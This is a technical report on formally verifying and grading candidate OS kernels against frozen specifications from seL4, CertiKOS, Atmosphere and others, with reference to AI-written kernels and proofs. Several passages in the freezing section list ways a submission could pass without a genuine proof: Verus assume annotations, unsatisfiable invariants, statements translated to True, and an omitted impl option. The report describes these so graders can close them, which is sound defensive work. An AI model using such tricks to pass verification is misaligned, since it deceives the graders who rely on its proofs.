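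A deep specification captures everything a client can observe about an implementation. Gu and colleagues formalize this as implementation independence, which means that any two implementations of the same deep specification behave equivalently in every context.

The property follows from contextual refinement. Suppose two modules, M1 and M2, both implement L2, and a program P never gets stuck on L2. Anything P does with either module is something it could do on L2. Because L2 is deterministic, P can do only one thing on L2 for given inputs from outside, so it does the same thing with M1 as with M2.

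Without determinism, the last step fails. seL4's loose specification isn't deep, because two kernels that make different choices can both refine it and a program may be able to tell them apart. Gu and colleagues note that a deep specification could be nondeterministic if no complete program could observe the difference, but they left such specifications for future work. A specification of the factorial function that only requires any returned answer to be correct also isn't deep, since one implementation could return the answer and another could loop forever.

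Implementation independence means that all passing kernels behave alike, so they all behave like CertiKOS. This is a drawback for a grader, because a candidate passes only if no program can distinguish it from CertiKOS, except by things outside the model, such as speed.

The property also assumes that clients reach a layer's state only through its interface. Suppose a program could call both an operation that takes a thread off a queue and a lower-level operation that overwrites a single link in the list behind that queue. The overwrite might leave memory that no longer represents any queue, and the proof about the first operation would then not apply. CertiKOS prevents this by giving each interface a single abstract state and preventing all code above it from accessing the module's variables, so a module that needs the raw links must be placed below the queue layer.

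A simulation proof can also succeed for code that leaks a secret if the state relation leaves out a public variable. *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (Costanzo, Shao and Gu, 2016) gives an example in which x and y are secret and z is public. The specification swaps x and y and leaves z alone. The code first copies x into z to perform the swap, so the secret value 42 ends up in a public variable. The simulation proof still succeeds if the state relation compares only x and y. Costanzo and colleagues therefore require that whenever two specification states look the same to an observer, the implementation states that represent them look the same too. The grader's rule that related states must look the same from outside also excludes the faulty relation.

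### A thread queue and a page allocator

Gu and colleagues' main example is a module for thread queues. The C code has 64 thread records and 64 queues. Each thread record contains the thread's state and links to the previous and next threads, and each queue has a head and a tail. The abstract state of the interface above this code records each thread's state and represents each queue as a list of thread numbers, without links. Taking a thread off a queue returns the first thread number in the list and leaves the rest.

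The developers split the proof in two. They first wrote an intermediate specification that closely resembles the C code, with records, links, a head and a tail, and proved that the code implements it. They then proved that the operations on linked records match the operations on plain lists. The second proof involves no code, so the developers could ignore the details of C while reasoning about the shape of the list.

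Now suppose a candidate stores each queue in a ring buffer, which is an array of 64 slots with a starting position and a count. To take a thread off the queue, the code reads the slot at the starting position, moves the start forward by one and reduces the count. After slot 63 it continues at slot 0. A queue with threads 4, 7 and 2 might then look like this:

| | Linked list | Ring buffer |
|---|---|---|
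| Abstract state | [4, 7, 2] | [4, 7, 2] |
| Data in memory | head 4, tail 2, links 4 ↔ 7 ↔ 2 | start 62, count 3; slots 62, 63 and 0 hold 4, 7 and 2 |
| After taking one thread | head 7, tail 2, links 7 ↔ 2 | start 63, count 2 |
| First proof | The C code matches operations on linked records | The C code matches operations on an array, a start and a count |
| Second proof | Following the links from the head gives the list | Reading the slots from the start gives the list |
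| Main invariants | Links agree in both directions; no thread is in two queues | The count is at most 64; no thread appears twice |
| Proofs of the layers above | Already exist | Reusable unchanged |

Both modules implement the list interface, so the scheduler and everything above it work with either. The intermediate specification describes links, so it does not apply to the ring buffer, which has none. If the grader chose an interface whose operations read and write single links, the ring buffer would fail.

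The new proofs would still be substantial. *Certified Concurrent Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2018) reports 2,821 lines of proof about the code and 3,647 lines of simulation proof for CertiKOS's own queue module, which has 377 lines of source. A ring buffer has no links to repair, so its proofs might be shorter.

The page allocator's specification leaves less freedom. In the 2015 paper's simplified version, a table has an entry for each of about a million pages, and the allocator must return the first free page. Another programmer might keep free pages on a stack and return the most recently freed one, which avoids the search. If pages 3 and 5 are free and 5 is on top of the stack, this allocator returns 5 where the specification requires 3. No state relation can hide the difference, because the operation returns the page number to the caller.

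The same allocator could still pass as part of a complete kernel. A user program uses only virtual addresses, which the page tables translate into physical ones. The proof could therefore use a relation that renames pages, so that the candidate's page 5 represents page 3 of the specification. A program that reads its memory gets the same bytes either way. The author would have to carry this renaming through the proof of every operation that touches a page, which is laborious but possible.

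### Grading at the system-call interface

The topmost interface is the natural target for a whole kernel. Costanzo and colleagues based their security proof on a version with 32 layers and message passing switched off. In that version, the topmost interface's abstract state has 32 fields, including a map of allocated pages, a page map for each process, and each process's saved registers and memory quota. The interface has only nine operations, including creating a process, yielding the processor, asking for the remaining quota and printing.

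*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) lists 29 system calls for mC2, the concurrent CertiKOS kernel, 15 of them for controlling virtual machines. The specification of these calls takes 450 lines of Coq, and the hardware model takes another 943. A grader who uses only the top interface can skip most of the other specifications, including the 5,249 lines for mC2's kernel functions.

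This interface lets a candidate kernel use any internal design, including any queue, allocator and division into modules, as long as a relation connects its data to the 32 fields. But the operations are deterministic, and they expose some of CertiKOS's choices.

Scheduling is the simplest case. When a process yields in Costanzo and colleagues' version, the specification requires the process at the head of the ready queue to run next, which again excludes a kernel that schedules last-in-first-out.

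Memory quotas are a less obvious case. When a program touches an address that has no page yet, the kernel allocates one or two pages and counts them against the process's quota. The second page is presumably for the page table, which has two levels. The program can work out how many pages the kernel used by checking its remaining quota before and after. A candidate that set aside memory for all its page tables at boot would isolate processes just as well, but it would report different quotas and fail.

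The division into operations also reflects CertiKOS's code. Yielding takes two operations. `sys_yield` saves the old process's registers and loads the new one's, then `start_user` turns on address translation and leaves kernel mode. The developers split them because loading the new registers changes which instruction runs next, so it has to come last in an operation. A candidate might do all this in one piece of assembly without affecting how user programs behave, but the layer judgement requires code for each operation of the interface. The candidate's author would have to provide a separate `start_user` or prove contextual refinement for user programs directly.

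CertiKOS's interfaces cover startup better than seL4's abstract specification, which has a dummy initial state. A whole-machine interface includes the initial abstract state, and the developers verified most of the kernel's initialization. They did not verify the earliest setup code, the bootloader, or the code that loads a program file into a new process, so a passing candidate could still fail to start because of problems in those parts.

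### Grading module by module

A grader could instead mark each module separately. The grader would supply two interfaces, L1 and L2, and ask for code that implements L2 on top of L1, with a proof. If the candidate's queue module passes and the page-table module fails, the queue module's result stands, because its proof depends only on the interface below it. The passing module can also replace the original in CertiKOS, where the existing proofs of the higher layers still apply.

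CertiKOS's mC2 kernel includes two kinds of lock that meet the same specification. A lock ensures that only one processor at a time uses some shared data. A ticket lock gives each waiting processor a number and admits them in numerical order, while an MCS lock keeps the waiting processors in a linked list. The ticket lock takes 74 lines of source and the MCS lock 287. Gu and colleagues reported in 2018 that either can replace the other without affecting any proof in the modules that use locks. This is good evidence for implementation independence in practice, although the same team wrote both locks and the specification.

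An interface in the middle of the stack can also serve as the top of a smaller kernel. To make a version for embedded devices, Gu and colleagues removed the 12 layers for virtualization and traps, along with virtual memory. They did not have to write new specifications for the operations now at the top.

However, marking modules requires the candidate to adopt CertiKOS's decomposition. The candidate's modules must manage the same data, offer the same operations and call only the modules below them. A page allocator might reasonably call the process manager to stop a process when memory runs out, but CertiKOS doesn't allow this call because its process manager sits above the allocator. In such a kernel, the grader would have to treat everything from the allocator to the process manager as one module.

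Allocators commonly store the list of free pages inside the free pages themselves, which are otherwise unused. CertiKOS's state relation requires ordinary memory to hold the same values above and below a layer, except in variables that the layer hides. An allocator that writes into free pages would satisfy this requirement only if the interface left their contents unspecified.

A grader can reduce these problems by using fewer interfaces. Using the six groups in the table at the start of this section would give six marks and allow any arrangement of code within each group. This would still exclude the stack-based page allocator, because the page number is visible at the boundary between physical and virtual memory. Module marks and a mark for the whole kernel therefore measure different things, and a low module mark doesn't imply that the kernel is wrong.

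Module grading suits an AI system that receives the interfaces in advance. The system could write one small module at a time against a precise target, and a failed proof would point to a small piece of code. A kernel that already exists and has its own design can realistically be graded only against the system-call interface.

### Several processors

When several processors run the kernel at once, the state of a shared object can change between any two instructions. In mC2's interfaces, every operation on a shared object therefore adds an event to a global log, and a function replays the log to compute the object's current state. Suppose the log records that processor 0 added threads 2 and 3 to an empty queue and processor 1 then added thread 5. Replaying these events gives the queue [2, 3, 5], so the next removal returns thread 2.

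A module's correctness proof covers one processor at a time and models the others as a source of events. The interface specifies what the proof may assume about those events, for example that another processor releases any lock it holds within a bounded number of steps, and what the module must guarantee in return. The proofs for different processors combine if the guarantees in each imply the assumptions in the others.

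A lock's code may read a counter many times while it waits, and each read is an event at the lowest level. The interface above replaces this sequence with a single event, "acquired". The layer for shared queues merges acquiring the lock, changing the queue and releasing the lock into one event, so programs above can treat the whole operation as a single step.

This style of specification exposed a bug in mC2's ticket lock that all of the team's tests had missed. Gu and colleagues found that the first version of the lock didn't satisfy its specification. It made a processor wait while the number being served was less than the processor's ticket. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so the counter returns to 0 after about four billion tickets. A processor that drew ticket 0 would enter immediately, even if another processor held the lock, because the number being served was not less than 0. The correct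 code waits until the two numbers are equal.

The concurrent version adds little coupling at the system-call interface. The order in which processors act is an input to the specification, and the theorem only requires that each real execution match the specification under some order. Candidates whose locks lead to different orders can therefore still pass. But the proof also has to show that every system call eventually returns. If waiting processors race for a lock, one of them could wait forever, so a candidate with such a lock would probably fail. Most kernel developers would accept the requirement that system calls return, at least in principle.

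Coupling increases further at the intermediate interfaces, where a module must produce the events the interface names and follow its locking rules. For example, a queue that uses special processor instructions instead of a lock could satisfy the shared-queue interface, where a removal is a single event, but it has nothing that implements the lock interface below. In mC2, each processor has its own queue of ready threads, and a thread that another processor wakes returns to its own processor. A scheduler that moves threads to idle processors would not match the interfaces that describe these queues.

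mC2's proof also assumes that all processors see memory operations in one common order, which real x86 processors don't guarantee. Gu and colleagues expect the proof to remain valid on real hardware because the kernel synchronizes its access to shared memory, but they had not formalized that argument. A candidate whose correctness depends on the weaker ordering rules of real processors would need a different hardware model at the bottom of the stack.

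## Choosing a specification and freezing it as the target

seL4's abstract specification and CertiKOS's system-call interface are not the only possible targets. Some of the alternatives leave more freedom to an independent author, and others suit a candidate in Rust, a systems language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. In the table, Verus is a tool that checks Rust code against specifications, and Z3 is an automatic solver.

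| Specification | What it covers | Coupling | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 interface | Ten system calls: threads, memory, messages, scheduling | High in its detailed model, low in its reusable one | Isabelle/HOL |
| capDL | Which capabilities exist and who holds them | seL4's kinds of object and capability | Isabelle/HOL |
| seL4 as a separation kernel | Notifications only | Inherited from the full abstract specification | Isabelle/HOL |
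| Atmosphere | System calls of a complete microkernel | Pointers and page-allocator state are visible | Rust with Verus |
| NRKernel | A page table | Low | Rust with Verus |
| Hyperkernel | 49 system calls, one processor | Interface shaped by the solver's limits | Python with Z3 |
| NOVA | Binary interface of a small hypervisor, in part | NOVA's own calls | A logic for C++ |

The 2024 Isabelle specification of L4, the microkernel family that includes seL4, was written for reuse across implementations. It is based on the L4 reference manual, supplemented by the source code of one L4 kernel, Pistachio. The work took about 15 person-months and produced 1,500 lines of specification and 29,000 lines of proof. The proof covers only the specification itself, and the proof of Pistachio's code was left for later.

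The specification contains two models. The state fields in the detailed one follow Pistachio's data structures. Where the manual didn't explain how a call treats interrupt threads, the specification follows Pistachio. It also follows Pistachio where the two disagree about which field identifies the thread that handles an interrupt. A kernel that follows the manual could therefore fail to meet the specification.

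The reusable model avoids such details. It takes the initial state and the step function as parameters and requires a proof of general safety properties, such as that every active thread exists. It leaves out functional correctness because that depends too much on the implementation. This makes the model very weak. A kernel that ignored every system call would pass as long as it started in a safe state, because its state would never change.

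seL4's repository contains two smaller specifications alongside the abstract specification. The seL4 developers describe one of them, the capDL specification (named after a "capability distribution language"), as modelling the protection state and leaving out memory contents and the details of execution. A candidate could garble every message and still satisfy it, as long as no program gained a right it should not have.

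seL4's *Static Separation Kernel API* removes all system calls except notifications, so programs can signal one another but can't create anything. A separate proof shows that seL4 is equivalent to this reduced kernel when someone configures it appropriately. The reduced kernel has no revocation, no object creation and no message transfer, and these operations account for much of the coupling in the full specification. This makes it a good first exercise for a grader, though it would say little about a candidate's ability to do anything else.

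Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, presented a verified microkernel of 6,000 lines of Rust. Their top-level specification takes 2,900 lines. For `mmap`, the call that gives a process more memory, it includes these conditions:

```
every thread is unchanged
every address outside the requested range maps to what it did before
every newly mapped page was free before the call
each address in the range gets a page of its own
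```

These conditions don't prescribe which free page the kernel picks, so they allow the stack-based allocator that fails against CertiKOS's interface. But the specification does expose other choices, since it names threads, processes and pages by their pointers and includes the allocator's sets of free, allocated, mapped and merged pages. Atmosphere gives each kernel object whole pages, so a candidate that packed several threads into one page would have no natural way to match those sets. Chen and colleagues exposed these sets to prove that one isolated group of processes can't exhaust the memory of another.

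Despite its name, NRKernel is only a page table. It belongs to NrOS, a research kernel written in Rust, and *Verified Page Table for NrOS* proves that the code, combined with a model of the memory hardware, behaves as a user process expects. Brun, Achermann and colleagues (2023) explain the idea behind this in *Beyond isolation*. They argue that the specifications of seL4, CertiKOS and Hyperkernel serve mainly to prove properties such as isolation, while verifying an application requires knowing what a process sees. For example, a kernel that creates a thread may allocate records and update its scheduler, but in their specification the only change would be that the process has a new thread.

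Of the designs in the table, this one would constrain a candidate's internals least, but it can still contain decisions about visible behavior. For example, Brun and colleagues' simplified `read` call must return as many bytes as the buffer and the rest of the file allow, so a kernel that sometimes returned fewer, as Unix permits, would fail. At the time of their paper, Brun and colleagues also had not settled how to describe changes that other threads make during a call, and they had verified only the page table.

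NOVA's specification is further along but incomplete. *A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor's ABI* describes the calls that programs make and their ordinary memory accesses, which depend on page tables that NOVA controls. Steinberg's *NOVA Microhypervisor* (2026) gives each call a status from "missing" to "complete" and lists memory spaces as work still to do.

### How much to demand

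Refinement is transitive, so if specification A refines specification B, every kernel that refines A also refines B. B therefore admits at least as many kernels as A, and a pass against B guarantees no more than a pass against A.

Hyperkernel comes with two specifications of different strengths. Its state-machine specification gives the new state after each call. Its declarative specification lists properties that every state must have, one of which is that a page has an owner exactly when it isn't free. A kernel that gives a requested page to the wrong process still satisfies this property if it records that process as the owner. The state-machine specification excludes such a kernel because it specifies which process gets the page.

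But the state machine also fixes Hyperkernel's interface, which makes a program that opens a file choose the number it will use to refer to that file. Most kernels pick a free number themselves. Chen and colleagues trace this difference to the proof method, which required every path through the kernel to be finite. A candidate kernel graded against this specification would have to copy a restriction that only helped an automatic solver.

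A grader can use a weak specification for partial marks. A candidate could first be tested on capability protection and later on the full behavior of its calls. A theorem can cover just one kind of output, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about xv6 does with console output. For a whole usable kernel, though, the target must define what each call does. Of the specifications considered so far, those of seL4, CertiKOS, Hyperkernel and Atmosphere do this and also come with a proof about real code.

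A candidate's author can't reuse most of that proof, but it still shows that at least one kernel can satisfy the specification. The author therefore can't blame a failed proof on contradictory requirements, whereas they might with the L4 specification.

### Reusing a specification or generating one

If no existing specification fits, a grader could ask a language model to write one. *OSVBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, and BODHI's result comes from the same benchmark.

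Li and colleagues took 49 of Hyperkernel's system calls and wrote an English description of each. They then made 245 tasks, 49 with correct C code and 196 with one to five injected bugs. A model received the description, the code, the verifier's assumptions and five worked examples, and had to write the state-machine specification for the call. To score the answer, they ran Hyperkernel's verifier with the model's specification and again with a reference specification. The answer counted as correct only if both runs gave the same verdict on every kernel implementation.

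Doubao-1.5-pro scored highest of the 12 models, at 55.10%, which BODHI later exceeded. Without worked examples, every model Li and colleagues tried scored 0%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

More important for grading, bugs in the code can make a generated specification worse even when the English description is correct. Every task had a correct description, yet in 53 of 60 comparisons a model did worse with buggy code than with correct code. Doubao-1.5-pro fell from 63.27% on correct code to 40.74% on code with buffer overflows.

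BODHI scored 96.73%, which leaves eight wrong answers in 245. Researchers can count these errors because a reference specification exists. A grader who generated a specification for a new kind of kernel would have no reference to show which calls were wrong. Li and colleagues also kept the declarative specification fixed in every task. They explain that if the models had written it too, verification might have succeeded only because the specification's properties were too weak to catch errors.

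### Freezing the target

Researchers already use frozen specifications to test whether AI systems can write proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) turns functions from verified Rust systems into separate tasks, 157 of them from Atmosphere. Another 204 come from NRKernel, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026). Each task keeps the original code and every definition the proof needs, so an AI system that fails a task has failed to write the proof. Grading a new kernel requires more preparation because the code is new as well as the proof.

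The grader starts by fixing the version of the specification and everything it imports. The separation-kernel specification has only three theory files, but they use parts of the full abstract specification. The refactoring of 1 May 2025 changed the top-level file of the three, and changes to the imported files could alter the meaning of all three. The grader should therefore record the exact commit of the whole repository and the version of the proof assistant.

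The next step is to choose the processor and the configuration. The build instructions for the separation-kernel specification are for 32-bit ARM. Other choices, such as the number of processor cores, may determine whether the theorem applies.

The checking command also needs to be frozen. NRKernel's command has an `impl` option. Without it, Verus checks only the abstract state machine, so a grader who forgot the option could get a clean report for an implementation that Verus never examined. The command also limits how much work the solver may do, and the same proof might fail under a different limit.

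The candidate's author must not change any definition that appears in the final theorem's statement, directly or through other definitions. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) enforced a similar rule while AI agents ported a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean. The researchers accepted a proof only if it proved the exact agreed statement, left existing definitions and proofs intact, built successfully and relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

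In Verus, the line between specification and code is harder to draw. Atmosphere's condition for `mmap` takes two values of type `Kernel`, which is also the type the code operates on, so a candidate with different data structures needs a different `Kernel`. Before freezing the specification, a grader would have to define a separate type for the abstract state and let each candidate supply a function from its own data to that type. The grader could test the edited specification by verifying Atmosphere against it again.

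Verus also has annotations that make it assume a function's specification holds without checking the function. *VeruSAGE-Bench* uses them to isolate one proof at a time, but a grader has to ban them from submissions, except on hardware operations the grader has approved.

A candidate can also pass without a real proof through its invariants. Atmosphere's `mmap` may assume that the kernel is well-formed on entry and must leave it well-formed on exit. The definition of "well-formed" depends on the data structures, so the candidate's author has to write it. If no state could satisfy that definition, Verus would accept every system call because the assumption on entry would never be true. The grader must therefore also require a proof that the kernel starts in a well-formed state. Atmosphere's boot and initialization code is unverified, so the grader may have to add this requirement.

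Finally, the grader needs a procedure for handling errors in the specification. A candidate's developers should be able to report errors but not correct them, because a change that makes a proof possible may also remove a requirement the candidate violates. Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They reopened a frozen statement only when someone had a Lean-checked counterexample, not when a proof search stalled.

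One of their frozen statements was missing two assumptions about a floating-point format. The agents found values (precision 2, maximum exponent 1, mantissa 1, exponent 0) for which the statement was false. Those values violated the assumptions in the Rocq original, so the mistake was in the translation. The agents then restored the assumptions and completed the proof.

A counterexample suits a statement that should be true. A kernel specification can also be wrong because it permits something its authors never intended, or forbids something they wanted. Someone independent of the candidate, ideally the specification's maintainers, has to make that judgement. Each correction should produce a new numbered version, and each grade should state the version it refers to. Whether an older grade carries over depends on the direction of the change:

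| Corrected specification | Earlier passes | Earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Allows more than before | Stand, after one proof that the old version refines the new | The candidate may try again |
| Allows less than before | Need a new proof | Stand if the grader observed a forbidden behavior |
| Allows more in some cases and less in others | Need a new proof | Need a fresh look |

The table applies only to the refinement grade. If the correction allows more behavior, someone must also check whether the security properties proved for the old specification still hold.

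### A candidate in Rust

seL4's automatic translation into Isabelle accepts only C, so a Rust candidate needs either a formal account of what Rust code does or a proof about the compiled program.

Rust has no single agreed formal semantics. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) cites several partial ones, including KRust, an executable semantics, and Stacked Borrows, a set of rules about when two pointers may refer to the same memory. *Corten* (2026) is about what its title calls foundational verification of Rust programs, which usually means that a proof assistant checks the argument down to a definition of the language. A grader who wants to keep seL4's or CertiKOS's specification in its original proof assistant would need a definition of Rust there that covers the low-level operations kernels use.

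Verus is a more developed option, but it requires a specification in its own dialect of Rust. The programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after each function, and Verus turns the code and conditions into formulas for the Z3 solver. Code that follows a raw pointer must include a permission, which exists only in the proof and can't be copied. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so Verus rejects code that reads memory after freeing it.

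*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance et al.) reports case studies with 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof. Verus can also verify a complete microkernel, Atmosphere. It checks Atmosphere in under 20 seconds on a laptop, so a grader could recheck a similar submission after every change.

However, Atmosphere's developers designed their data structures to suit the solver, Z3. It unfolds a recursive definition only a limited number of times, which makes proofs about trees difficult. So they kept the permissions for all nodes of a tree in one flat table, and stored each node's full path from the root as extra data for the proof. They could then state facts about the whole tree without recursion.

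There is less evidence about Rust code whose authors didn't plan for a proof. Gordon and colleagues (2025) used Verus to verify one key property of a bootloader, to explore how well the tool suits existing code. A larger effort concerns Asterinas, a general-purpose Rust kernel. Asterinas' *Towards Practical Formal Verification for a General-Purpose OS in Rust* (2025) reports that the developers had verified 11 of 14 priority targets, with about 6,000 lines of specification and 2,000 of proof for 2,000 lines of code. They found a race condition that might have freed part of a page table too early. But they verified only selected parts of the kernel, against specifications they wrote for that code.

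*Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (Bílý, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) separates the target from the code more clearly. The target is an abstract machine with a set of legal transitions. The prover marks the places in the program where the abstract state changes, and the tool checks that each change is legal. The marks disappear when the program is compiled, so the prover can add them to an existing program without rewriting it. The largest example is a simplified version of the caching server Memcached. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a kernel.

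A grader can also avoid Rust's semantics by verifying the compiler's output. Hyperkernel's verifier works on LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the standard Rust compiler also generates. Its fully automatic method requires loops with fixed bounds and forbids recursion, as Brun and colleagues note, so many kernels would not qualify. A proof about the final machine code, like the one for xv6, does not have these restrictions, but machine code lacks the structure and types that make Rust code easier to reason about.

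For an AI system that writes a kernel from scratch, Verus looks like the most practical choice today, since the system can write its code to suit the tool. But a pass would depend on Verus and Z3 being correct, since neither Isabelle nor Rocq checks the result. If the target is seL4's specification, someone must also translate it into Verus first.

### Moving a specification to another proof assistant

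Wang and colleagues' port of CompCert to Lean is the best evidence on how such a translation might go. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the assembly it produces behaves as the source program allows, and its model of C also supports verified kernels. One expert directed AI agents that translated the compiler's verified core from 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, and only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them gave technical direction.

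The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most proofs for later. The translated files built without errors, but a first audit against the Rocq source found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`. Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of each one. If the refinement theorem in a grading task became `True` in the same way, every candidate kernel would pass with a formally valid proof.

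Wang and colleagues therefore completed 11 broad rounds of review before starting the main proof work. Review and repair used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens, but two faulty translations remained, and agents found them only when they tried to prove theorems that depended on them. The proof attempts exposed these mistakes because they made statements false or unprovable. A mistake that makes a statement too weak does not block the proof in this way, so it can easily go unnoticed.

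They also ran both compilers on 18,807 programs and got identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. 202 functions from the specification gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. There is no machine-checked proof that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones, so the only evidence that they match is the reviews and tests.

Translating a kernel specification is a much smaller job. Wang and colleagues point out that CompCert's final guarantee depends on the meaning of the source and target languages, and that the intermediate stages need not correspond. Likewise, a grader needs an exact translation of the specification, the hardware model and the theorem that connects them, but not of the old kernel's internal layers. For CertiKOS's mC2, the system-call specification and hardware model together take about 1,400 lines of Rocq. People could read those lines one by one, although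 they would also have to check the library definitions the lines use.

Tests on random inputs should work for CertiKOS's deterministic operations too. They are harder for seL4's loose specification, because the test has to compare sets of outcomes. For both, the grader should also try kernels with deliberate faults. For example, if someone can prove in the new proof assistant that a kernel ignoring every system call meets the translated specification, the translation has lost part of the original specification.

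## Working out which proofs can be kept

Once the specification is frozen, the candidate's author can work out how much of seL4's existing proof still applies. Theorems about the abstract specification alone remain useful whatever code implements it. A theorem about seL4's code or data structures is still true of seL4, but it doesn't cover the candidate.

The L4.verified repository has a separate directory for each of its main proofs, so the verdicts can follow its layout:

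| Proof and directory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants of the abstract specification (`invariant-abstract`) | Kept | They concern only the specification |
| Refinement to the executable specification (`refine`) | Kept if the candidate adopts seL4's executable specification, otherwise redone | The state relation refers to seL4's lists and queues |
| Refinement to C (`crefine`) | Redone | It concerns seL4's C functions and variables |
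| Binary correctness (`asmrefine`) | Redone, largely by a tool if the candidate is in C | It compares seL4's C functions with their compiled versions |
| Integrity and authority confinement (`access-control`) | Kept | They concern single steps of the specification |
| Confidentiality (`infoflow`) | Kept if the candidate refines the deterministic version | A looser specification allows kernels that leak |
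| Link to capDL (`drefine`) | Kept | It compares two specifications |
| Libraries and proof tools (`lib`, `tools`) | Kept, but some are useful only for C | They are mostly independent of any one kernel |

Authority confinement means that no program can gain more rights than a given policy allows. Like every kept theorem in the table, it applies to the candidate only after someone has proved that the candidate refines the specification.

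The verdicts are for 32-bit ARM, which has the most complete set of proofs. Other processors tend to have only some of them, so a RISC-V candidate may keep fewer of the proofs. According to the repository's README, even the abstract specification depends directly on files that the build generates from seL4's C code or Haskell model. An author who deletes the old kernel before adding a new one could break the specification, so the grader should freeze the generated files too.

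### How a theorem about the specification reaches a new kernel

Klein and colleagues counted about 75 invariants of the abstract specification in 2009, about 80 of the executable specification and none of the C code. Write `J(a)` for the abstract invariants taken together. The kept theorem is:

`If J(a), and the specification can step from a to a′, then J(a′).`

The candidate's state doesn't appear in this statement, so replacing the code can't affect it. The theorem also makes the candidate's own proof easier. With `R` for the new state relation and `I` for the candidate's own invariants, the step condition becomes:

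`If R(a, c), J(a) and I(c), and the candidate can step from c to c′, then the specification can step, on the same event, from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) and I(c′).`

The author can assume `J(a)` here and does not have to prove `J(a′)`, because it follows from the kept theorem. The state relation also translates each abstract invariant into a fact about the candidate's data.

Klein and colleagues give an example of how much such facts can save. seL4 needs only one local check to decide whether it can safely reuse a block of untyped memory, because of three invariants:

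1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If an untyped capability covers part of the memory of another capability, it is a descendant of that capability in the derivation tree.
3. If a capability refers to an object inside the memory of an untyped capability, it is a descendant of that untyped capability.

If an untyped capability has no children, then no capability refers to any object in its memory and none of those objects contains a reference, so the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

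seL4's code tests for children by comparing pointers in its linked list, and this test is correct only because of further invariants about the list. Suppose a candidate instead reserves a table at boot that records each capability's parent and its number of children. The author must prove that each count equals the number of entries that name the capability as their parent. The three invariants then show that reuse is safe whenever the count is 0, and the author doesn't have to repeat that argument.

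The theorem in `refine` doesn't apply to this candidate, because the theorem's state relation connects the derivation tree to seL4's linked list. The C proof doesn't apply either, because its own state relation connects the executable specification to the translated C code, according to L4.verified's *C Refinement Proof*.

The abstract invariants also have to hold when the kernel starts. The seL4 proof assumes that the boot code, about 1,200 unverified lines, establishes them. A grader can accept the same assumption for a candidate's new and untested boot code, or require a proof.

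### Integrity, confidentiality and capDL

To apply the integrity theorem, someone first writes an access-control policy. The policy labels every object in the system and lists the rights each label has over the others. If the kernel's state agrees with the policy before a step, authority confinement guarantees that it still agrees afterwards. Integrity guarantees that the running program changed only what the policy allows. Both guarantees carry over to every kernel that refines either version of the specification.

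Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the proofs took 7.4 person-months and 10,500 lines, and estimated that a proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long. How much the candidate's users benefit depends on what the grader's theorem compares. If it compares only registers and user memory, the integrity result covers only changes to those. A claim about the kernel's internal objects, such as that a program can't suspend another program's thread, needs the stronger theorem with an abstraction function.

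Confidentiality carries over only if the specification fully determines everything that a partition (a group of programs that the policy separates from others) could observe. The loose version does not, so the candidate kernel must refine the deterministic version.

The theorem compares two states that look the same to a partition P. If the running partition may send information to P, the states must also look the same to the running partition. The kernel takes one step from each state, and the resulting states must still look the same to P. The full theorem extends this to any number of steps.

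The candidate's author must also use a more detailed model of user programs. The original refinement theorem used a model in which a program could change any memory that user programs can access. The seL4 team later limited each program in the model to the pages mapped for it, because the confidentiality proof depends on that limit. A candidate whose proof uses only the original model doesn't inherit confidentiality.

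Several other assumptions concern the system's configuration and are the same for any candidate. Interrupts other than the timer must be off, devices must not access memory directly, and no partition may have the authority to destroy a resource it shares with another.

One assumption depends on the candidate's code, namely that the kernel clears any information outside the model that a program could still read after the processor switches partitions. For example, a candidate might leave one partition's data in a hardware register that isn't in the model. The refinement proof wouldn't detect this, so the grader has to check for it separately. The theorem also barely covers timing leaks, so a candidate could leak more through timing than seL4 does without failing.

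An author who wants a different scheduler can still prove confidentiality by writing a new deterministic specification and proving the property for it. The candidate must refine the new specification, which must in turn refine the loose version. For seL4, making the specification deterministic and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months, and proving confidentiality took another 20.4. Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

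The proof that the abstract specification refines the capDL model of capabilities can be kept without any such condition, so any passing candidate also refines the capDL model. That proof took 17.2 person-months.

A related proof shows that a program for setting up an seL4 system from a capDL description either halts or creates the objects and capabilities described, though their physical addresses may differ. The proof covers only the program's design, and the program's C code was still unverified in 2014. The proof also assumes a particular state directly after boot, which a candidate's boot code would have to reproduce.

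### From C to machine code

seL4's binary proof has to be redone for every new kernel, but a tool does most of the work. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, explains the method. The tool translates each C function and its compiled version into graphs in a common language. It then tries to show that equivalent inputs to the two graphs give equivalent outputs. To do this, it asks an automatic solver for inputs on which the outputs differ, and if the solver proves that there are none, the compiled function is correct.

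Loops are harder because they can run any number of times. The tool searches for a relation between the two versions of the loop and proves it by induction. The search doesn't have to be trusted, because a separate phase checks what it finds.

The comparison also assumes that the C function never overflows an integer or dereferences a null pointer. For seL4, the C refinement proof establishes this, so a candidate's author must finish the C proof first.

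In 2014, with the GCC compiler at a low optimisation level, the tool handled all the functions in the original C proof except those that access the hardware directly. At the normal level it handled 214 of 266. By September 2025 the tool needed work to keep up with changes in seL4 and GCC. Spinale was rewriting it and had finished the checking phase but not the search. A grader who can't use the tool can take the proof only as far as the C code and trust the compiler, as the seL4 team did in 2009.

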